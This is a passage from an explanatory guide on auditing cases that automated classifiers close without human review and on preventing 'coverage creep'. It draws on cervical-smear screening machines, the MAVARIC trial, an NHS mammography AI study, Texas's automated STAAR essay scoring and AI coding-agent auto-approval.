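Telling auditors that the model called a case normal probably makes them miss more errors, as the earlier comparison of screening studies suggested. If knowing the model's verdict cut an auditor's catch rate from 90% to 30%, 1,500 clean audits would support only a claim that the error rate is below 0.67%. The organisation should hide the model's score and avoid putting these cases in a separate list headed "closed by the model", which also reveals the verdict.

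Audits also produce false alarms. If auditors wrongly flag 1% of the negatives they check, 350 audits a week give three or four false flags a week and one real miss about every three weeks. Counting every flag as a miss would put the miss rate at about ten times its true value. Each flag needs the same follow-up as a suspected positive from the ordinary queue before it counts as a miss.

### Which closed cases to check

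The simplest audit gives every closed case the same chance of selection. Positives are more common just below the threshold, so an organisation may audit more heavily there. To estimate the overall miss rate from that sample, it has to weight each audited case by the number of closed cases it represents.

The table uses the score bands from the earlier risk-coverage example. Each week, the lowest band has 3,000 cases with 1 positive, the middle band has 2,000 cases with 2 positives, and the band just below the threshold has 2,000 cases with 4 positives, so the true number of misses is 7 per week. Each design audits 350 cases a week for a year. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated number of misses per week.

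| Design | Lowest band | Middle band | Just below threshold | Misses found in a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 150 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 1.6 |
| Some extra near the threshold | 92 | 107 | 151 | 23 | 1.5 |
| Most near the threshold | 50 | 50 | 250 | 29 | 1.8 |

The second design is the best possible split for these numbers, but it barely improves on random sampling. The third finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate. Each audited case in its lowest band counts as 60 cases, so a single positive there adds 60 to that week's estimate.

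Concentrating audits near the threshold also makes auditors less likely to find the most worrying errors. A model can score an unfamiliar kind of tumour at 0.01%, and auditors would find it only by checking cases in the lowest score band. Random sampling is safer for measuring the miss rate. Extra audits near the threshold make sense if developers want more examples of misses for training, provided they record the sampling weights.

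With either kind of sample, the organisation can mix the audited cases into the ordinary queue unmarked, so that reviewers don't know the model called them normal and give them the same attention as any other file. The queue must not be sorted by score, or the audited cases would all sit at the bottom. The notice suggested earlier, "The model could not rule out a positive", would be untrue of these cases. It could become "The model could not rule out a positive in most of these cases, and a few are random checks."

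If some of the seeded cases that measure reviewers' accuracy are positives that the model closed, the organisation can also use them to estimate c, the rate at which reviewers catch such cases. At 18 confirmed misses a year, collecting enough of them to seed will take a long time, and the misses that auditors find are the easier ones.

An organisation can use later outcomes to check every closed case without an auditor. A hospital, for example, can compare its closed scans with a cancer registry, which records diagnoses across a region. The invented organisation closes 364 positive cases in a year. If half of those people receive a diagnosis within two years, the registry reveals 182 misses, ten times as many as the random audit finds. It also exposes auditors' mistakes, because an auditor will have cleared some of those patients' scans.

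Registry results have the drawbacks of other delayed outcomes, and some of their own. The registry misses patients who move away, and some patients with a normal result may ignore early symptoms and be diagnosed later than they otherwise would have been. Insurers depend more on audits, because a fraud that nobody suspects may never appear in any record.

### AutoPap and the slides nobody read

In 1998, American laboratories gained permission to leave some cervical smears unread by people if they used a machine called AutoPap. The machine, made by NeoPath, scanned the slides and picked out those most likely to be abnormal.

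The FDA approved AutoPap in September 1995 for rescreening slides that a cytologist, a specialist in examining cells, had already classed as normal (*Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System*, 1996). NeoPath then applied to have the machine examine slides before a cytologist did.

In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel recommended against that use and called for more prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary reading, according to *In Brief* in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. NeoPath added data on about 31,500 slides in August 1997, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The agenda in FDA's *Hematology and Pathology Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (1998) describes a machine that would select smears "designated for no further review". The panel met on 28 January 1998 and voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The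 Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*.

Approval followed on 5 May 1998. A copy of the FDA entry, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, gives the terms:

- The machine identifies up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review.
- It also identifies at least 15% of all successfully processed slides for a second manual review.
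- Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated "high risk".

A laboratory with 10,000 slides could leave 2,500 unread, but staff would have to read at least 1,500 of the others twice, so total readings would fall by at most 10% compared with reading every slide once. A later FDA entry, copied on PubAnnotation, extends the approval to a newer way of preparing slides and keeps the same percentages for unread and twice-read slides.

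The second manual reviews check the work of human readers, so the 15% can't include slides that nobody has read. The terms don't mention sampling the unread quarter, so a laboratory could follow them exactly and never learn how many abnormal slides it had filed as normal without anyone reading them.

The evidence for approval had a similar gap, at least as the press reported it. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a prospective study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap reduced both false negatives and false positives. CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reports that it found 33% more abnormal cells. These results are for the whole system, so, as in Córdoba, extra detections among the slides that people read could hide additional misses among those they didn't.

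### What MAVARIC found in the unread slides

AutoPap later became FocalPoint, and the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record now lists BD Diagnostics as the applicant. Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) tested FocalPoint and a rival system in *MAVARIC*, using cervical samples taken in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. Staff read 48,271 samples both by hand and with a machine's help, and doctors acted on the worse of the two results.

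The trial tested two uses of automation. In automation-assisted reading, the machine directed staff to 10 or 22 small areas of each slide, and they examined the rest only if something there looked abnormal. This method found 8% fewer of the lesions serious enough to treat than manual reading did. It missed 83 that manual reading found, and found 31 that manual reading missed. In most of the misses, the machine had pointed to the abnormal cells and the person had overlooked them. Staff also found the work more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues concluded that there were insufficient grounds to recommend automation-assisted reading.

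The second use of FocalPoint was to close slides. It marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22%) as needing no further review, and these held 10 of the 321 lesions serious enough to treat (3.1%). The miss rate among the closed slides was 0.22%, about a seventh of the rate of such lesions in all slides, though with only ten lesions the true figure could be from about 0.1% to 0.4%. FocalPoint did better with the slides it closed than people did with its help, and Kitchener and colleagues called the "no further review" label very reliable.

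The average combines two groups of slides with very different lesion rates. The 3,740 closed slides from routine screening had 2 lesions, or 0.05%. The other 829, mostly from women with an earlier abnormal result or from specialist clinics, had 8 lesions, or about 1%. This supports the FDA's decision to keep "high risk" slides away from the machine. A similar rule would suit any organisation that can recognise its riskier cases before the model scores them.

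Even these figures are subject to verification bias. If the machine and the manual reader both classified a woman's slide as normal, she usually had no further examination, so a lesion that both missed would not be among the ten. The trial's results compare the machine with manual reading but don't include every lesion that manual reading missed.

Kitchener and colleagues thought that closing slides would save money even if laboratories kept some quick manual checks for quality control. In the trial, staff did such a check by skimming each closed slide for about a minute and a half, compared with more than five minutes for a full reading. They caught none of the four most serious lesions. In the time it took to skim all 4,569 slides, they could have read about 1,150 in full and would probably have come across two or three of the ten lesions. A laboratory that wants to know its miss rate should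 instead fully read a random sample of closed slides.

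## Control the automated share when budgets tighten

Checking a random sample of the cases the model has closed costs money every week and usually finds no mistakes, so it is easy to cut when an organisation has to save. The next easiest saving is to let the model close more cases. Coverage creep is a rise over time in the share of cases the model closes, without new evidence that the added cases are safe to close.

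The automated share can rise too far without anyone making a reckless decision, because managers see the savings before the harm. Reviewers' pay appears in every budget, but the positives that the model closes come to light years later, if at all, when a patient falls ill or a fraudster tries again. A manager who raises coverage can show the saving in the next quarter's accounts, and may have changed jobs before anyone can count the misses.

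The table extends the invented organisation's example, assuming that reviewers spend 4 minutes on each deferred case and catch 90% of the positives they see.

| Coverage | Positives closed a week | Average closed-case miss rate | Share positive among the cases just added | Reviewers' hours a week | Positives found a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 200 | 84 |
| 80% | 14 | 0.18% | 0.70% | 133 | 77 |
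| 90% | 30 | 0.33% | 1.60% | 67 | 63 |

Each step saves up to 67 hours a week. The first step misses about six positives that reviewers would have found, or one for every 11 hours saved. The second misses about 14, or one for every 5 hours. This is hard to see in the average miss rate, which still sounds small at 0.33%. The last 1,000 cases added contain 16 positives, compared with an expected ten in a random 1,000 from the whole stream. By then the organisation is closing cases that its own model rates as more suspicious than average.

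The other figures managers see are no more alarming. Reviewers find 63 positives a week instead of 84, which looks like a fall in fraud or disease. At 90% coverage, a 5% audit checks 450 of the cases the model closes each week. In 22% of weeks it finds no positives, although the model is closing 30 positives a week.

Small increases in coverage are even harder to notice. Suppose coverage rises by one percentage point each quarter, and the seven extra positives between 70% and 80% are spread evenly. In the fourth quarter, the model closes about ten positives a week. The alarm suggested earlier, nine or more misses in a quarter's audits, would go off only about one time in five.

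### Three ways coverage rises

The simplest way for the automated share to grow is for someone to raise the uncertainty threshold for sending cases to people, often to clear a backlog. The higher threshold stays after the backlog is cleared because next year's budget assumes the smaller workload. If the model decides 80% of cases, the organisation needs about seven reviewers instead of ten, and once three have left, restoring the old threshold means hiring and training their replacements.

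Coverage can also rise when the threshold doesn't change. Suppose a model update halves every score. A case that used to score 0.9% now scores 0.45%, so it falls below the 0.5% threshold and is closed. Coverage rises from 70% to 80%, and the number of positives closed doubles. A change in the incoming cases, such as images from a new scanner, can have the same effect.

The NHS study of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, shows how far scores can move. The researchers set the AI's threshold using mammograms from about 2016. From late 2023, they ran it at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect any woman's care. After about two weeks, they compared how many women the AI would have recalled with how many the first human reader recalled.

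| | AI, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The researchers adjusted the threshold so that the AI would recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. Service 1 then met the target, but service 2 still missed it by more than three points.

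The AI ranked mammograms about as well as before, and the main change was a shift in its scores. The researchers suggest newer scanners, human readers who had become more cautious about recalling women, and a different mix of cases as causes. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer.

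In this study the scores shifted towards more recalls, and someone would soon notice the extra work. If the scores shifted as far the other way in design (a), where the model closes cases without a person seeing them, there would be less work, so nobody would complain.

The researchers' method of correcting the threshold also needs care in design (a). They used the recall rate because the first period had fewer than 30 cancers among 3,678 women and the later outcomes were years away. That was reasonable for a silent test. But if an organisation adjusts the threshold of a live system that closes cases until the workload looks right, it changes the system's coverage based only on evidence about workload.

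The third way is to cut the human checks. Suppose the invented organisation mixes 1,000 randomly chosen closed cases into the queue each week, as suggested earlier. These cases are mostly easy and take just over a minute each, so dropping them saves about 19 hours a week and reduces the share of all cases that people see from 40% to 30%. The model, the threshold and the model's share of decisions stay the same, so reports on them would not show the cut. An organisation that sets a minimum share for people to check can also lose protection this way, by lowering the minimum or by counting easier cases towards it.

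### Texas's written answers

Texas has published more than most about an automated share that it chose partly to save money. Pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) tests every year from third grade through high school, and the state uses the results to grade schools from A to F. A 2023 redesign increased the number of questions that pupils answer in their own words to six to seven times what it had been.

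In December 2023, the Texas Education Agency began using a scoring engine, software that learns from answers people have scored and predicts the score a person would give. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, saving $15–20 million a year. The agency later told The Austin Chronicle that the number of scorers fell by almost 10,000, from about 15,000, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. The net saving might be lower because it subtracts the cost of the engine, but that wouldn't explain the different scorer counts.

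The Texas Education Agency also committed, in *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), to sending at least 25% of answers to people "for each grade/subject and course". Answers that the engine scores with low confidence, or that use unusual language, go to people too. A person's score replaces the engine's. People score every answer on the Spanish-language tests.

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes what happened to 9.69 million answers in the reading and writing tests:

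1. Simple rules gave a score of zero to blank answers, refusals, essays of eight words or fewer and essays copied mostly from the passage. No person saw these.
2. The engine scored the rest, and a random tenth also went to people as a check. The scorers did not see the engine's score.
3. Answers that the engine found unusual went to expert scorers.
4. Answers in the lowest tenth for confidence went to people. A separate statistical model estimated this confidence by predicting whether the engine's score would match a person's.
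5. During the testing period, developers retrained the engine on the first human-scored random answers, then used it to score everything again. Any answer that it newly flagged went to a person.

People scored 28.2% of answers: about 9.6% as random checks, 2.3% because the answers were unusual and 16.4% because of low confidence. The engine or the simple rules scored the other 72% alone.

Retraining the engine in the middle of the tests is defensible because the agency checked the new version on a random sample. The agency required the engine to agree with human scorers nearly as often as human scorers agreed with each other, and the engine met that standard on all 24 questions.

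The random check seems to have left out the roughly 16% of third-grade essays that received an automatic zero in step 1, since it covered only 8.5% of third-grade essays instead of 10%. Blank essays don't need a second look, but an essay that copies 80% of its words from the passage may contain a sentence worth a point, and without a check no one would notice the wrong score.

### Whether the 25% minimum has held

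Overall, the human share exceeded the 25% minimum by three percentage points in spring 2024. But the minimum applies to each grade and course, and English II, the tenth-grade test, fell just short. People scored 24.7% of its 1.38 million answers, about 4,000 too few. In the other seven grades and courses, they scored about 26% to 32%. In a letter to testing coordinators about the December 2023 tests, the Texas Education Agency had described the human share as "about 25 percent". The English II share fits that description but is below the official minimum.

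The agency's report on the spring 2024 tests also considers letting only the retrained engine flag answers. That spring, the original engine and the retrained one each flagged roughly a tenth of answers for low confidence, and together they flagged 16.4%. With only the retrained engine flagging, the share of answers scored by people would probably fall to about 22%. To keep it at the 25% minimum, the agency proposed flagging more answers as low-confidence or enlarging the random sample.

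Later accounts give only round figures. The Dallas Morning News wrote in 2025 that computers score roughly three-quarters of written answers, and The Austin Chronicle wrote in 2026 that people double-check about a quarter. These figures restate the rule and are too imprecise to show whether people checked 28% or 23% of answers.

The available figures don't show coverage creep in Texas. The automated share rose once, from zero to about 72%, through an announced decision that followed a study of the 2023 answers. The shortfall in English II is a missed target, and one season's figures can't show a trend. If the agency published the same table every year, readers could check for one.

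The minimum is weaker protection than it looks, though, because the agency wrote it and can rewrite it. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals, in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), noted that state law doesn't specify whether people or machines should score the tests. The agency will soon have to decide again, because House Bill 8 replaces STAAR by the 2027–28 school year, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

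### What Dallas's rescoring requests show

School districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore an answer for a $50 fee, which the agency waives if the score rises. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), Dallas had more than 4,600 answers rescored in 2024, and about 43% gained points. In 2025 it sent 5,420 tests for rescoring, and 35% received higher scores. At one high school, rescoring moved seven pupils from failing an English test to passing it.

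These figures don't show that the engine scores a third of answers too low. Dallas chose which tests to send, and a district that pays for every failed request will send the ones most likely to rise. The agency also never lowers a score on review, so the figures leave out any answer that the engine scored too generously. Some of the requests involved answers that a person had originally scored.

The agency's reply errs in the opposite direction. It emphasises that scores changed on only about 6,200 of more than 3 million reading tests, or 0.2%. But people had rescored only 21,600 tests, and nobody checked the rest again. A Dallas principal said that parents at his school, most of them on low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a rescore.

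Dallas sent roughly 450 third-grade tests for rescoring. About 85% of the scores went up, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring went up, against 28% for all grades. The choice of which tests to send could alone produce a high rate, but it doesn't obviously explain why third grade differs so much from other grades. The agency could look for a cause by having people rescore a random sample of third-grade essays, including the automatic zeros.

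A group of districts had sued to stop the state from publishing its 2024 school ratings, partly because of the engine, but lost in July 2025. The state offered testimony from testing specialists, while the districts offered administrators' doubts about surprising results. The court held that such doubts could not count as evidence of unreliability without an expert. It added that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

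That is a fair point about essays, which have no correct answer apart from the scorers' judgement. But the court ruled on whether the education commissioner had broken the law, not on whether the engine is accurate. It found that he had followed the procedure by having a committee of experts validate the tests. It also took the funding as given. The commissioner had testified that automated scoring "would be necessary" without more state funding, and the tests produced about 15.8 million written answers that had to be scored within 21 days.

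Since December 2025, Texas has put more people back into scoring by automatically rescoring essays when a pupil's total is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). House Bill 8 requires this from 2027–28, but the agency started early, as it explained in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (an ECR is an essay answer). This is in effect a second deferral rule, alongside the one that sends people the answers the engine is unsure about. It also removes the $50 risk for these pupils. However, a pupil who has just reached a level because of the engine's mistake is not rescored.

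In September 2026, the state raised the scores of about 27,200 pupils after a review, but The Texas Tribune reported that the engine had scored none of the answers involved. These were short typed answers, such as single words, and the experts decided to accept more variants, like "ferst" for "first".

### Rises in other fields

Clinical laboratories have been closing cases automatically for longer. In autoverification, software checks each test result against a set of rules and releases it to the doctor unless a rule holds it back for a technologist. Krasowski and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*, reported that the share of results released this way at one laboratory rose from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years.

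That is a far bigger rise than anything in Texas, but it came with new and more sophisticated rules, such as checks for contaminated samples and physically improbable values. Laboratories also routinely run samples with known values through their analysers, so they can notice when the machine goes wrong. Nobody has an equivalent for scans that the model reports as normal. Still, the 99.5% figure is for results released, so a laboratory would also need to measure how many of those were wrong before it could call the rise justified.

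Programmers who use AI agents set their own coverage. An agent normally asks before it edits a file or runs a command, but the user can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users of its coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is closer to checking the agent's work than to letting it through unseen.

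This could be creep, or users could have learned which tasks are safe to hand over. People who trusted the agent less may also have stopped using it, which would raise the rate among those who remained. The same explanations could apply to the rise in approvals of agent-written code described earlier, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Neither figure measures how often the unexamined work was wrong.

Company risk reviews provide even less evidence. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to let AI handle up to 90% of its internal reviews of risks to users, such as privacy. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions. This is a plan and not a measured rise, but the low-risk label now determines coverage, so it matters who assigns it.

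A rise in coverage is justified if the organisation has tested the cases that move between the model and people. Suppose the invented organisation gets a better model that closes 80% of cases. In a paired trial, the new model closes 1,100 cases a week that the old one deferred, including one positive, and defers 100 that the old one closed, also including one positive. The number of positives closed stays at seven a week, and the miss rate among the newly closed cases is 0.09%, below the 0.11% cut-off worked out earlier. Raising the old model's threshold to reach 80% coverage would have closed 14 positives a week.

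### Controls to agree before the cuts

The invented organisation could require reviewers to decide at least 28% of cases each week. If the model deferred fewer, the system would send reviewers the highest-scoring closed cases until they reached 28%. After the update that halved every score, this rule would have returned 800 of the 1,000 extra closed cases to reviewers in the first week, including most of the positives.

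The random audit needs its own minimum. Otherwise a manager could meet the overall minimum by replacing difficult cases with random ones, most of which are quick to read. The organisation should also aim above the overall minimum, because English II fell below it by accident. It should report the figure separately for each type of case.

The organisation can set an alarm on coverage and check it every day, because measuring coverage doesn't require correct answers. With 10,000 cases a week, chance alone moves weekly coverage by about one point either way. A reading of 72% is therefore a reason to find out what has changed in the model or the incoming cases, even if no one has raised the threshold. So is a reading of 68%, since whatever made the model more cautious may also have made its ranking of cases less reliable.

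Anyone who proposes a higher threshold should have to state the miss rate among the cases it would add, which they can estimate from reviewers' records on those cases. For a move from 0.5% to 1%, thirteen weeks of records hold about 13,000 cases in that band, in which reviewers found about 82 positives. Allowing for the 10% of positives that reviewers miss, the true share is probably between 0.6% and 0.9%. The organisation has to collect this evidence before it starts closing these cases without review.

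Whether to approve then depends on how serious a miss is compared with a review. Suppose an insurer counts a missed fraud as 100 reviews. By the earlier formula, closing a case is worthwhile if its risk is below 1/90, or about 1.1%. The step to 80% coverage adds cases with a 0.7% risk, so the insurer should approve it. The step to 90% adds cases with a 1.6% risk, so the insurer should refuse it, even though the average miss rate at 90% coverage is only 0.33%. A hospital that counts a miss as 1,000 reviews should refuse both steps.

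The person who approves a change to the automated share should not be the one whose budget benefits from it. New versions of the model and any cut to the audit should need the same approval. Regulators use a related tool for medical software, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them. The NHS researchers call for such plans along with continuous monitoring.

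The organisation earlier accepted a 5% margin when it tested a new method against an old one. If it makes four changes and tests each only against the version before, every change could pass while the number of positives found falls from 90 a week to 73. Statisticians who run non-inferiority trials call this biocreep. Each proposed change should therefore also be compared with the last system in which people read everything, or with the trial that first justified closing cases automatically.

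Audits should grow with the automated share. A flat 5% audit would check only 50 of the 1,000 newly automated cases a week and would find a miss about once in three weeks. The organisation should check about 200 of them a week at first, while continuing the ordinary audit on the other 7,000. Reviewers used to spend 4 minutes on each newly automated case, so the extra checks take about 13 hours a week, a fifth of the time that the change saves. If the budget proposal for the change sets aside these hours from the saving, cutting the audit later means reopening the decision.

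The insurer should decide in advance what audit result will make it reverse the change. Four weeks of the extra audit covers 800 cases, in which it expects about six positives. If it reverses the change at 11 or more, it has about a 3% chance of doing so when the true rate is the one it approved. If the true rate is twice that, the chance is 56% after four weeks, and higher if it keeps counting.

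Going back also means reopening the cases that the model closed in the meantime. After four weeks there would be about 3,200 of them, which would take 213 hours to review. The Texas agency told the Chronicle that it has a similar rule: if the engine doesn't match human scoring well enough, the agency pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer.

A trigger only helps if people are available to act on it. Restoring 70% coverage takes 67 hours of reviewing a week, which reviewers with a full queue can't take on. The organisation should therefore keep the three reviewers it no longer needs until at least the end of the first audit period, and not count the saving in its budget before then.
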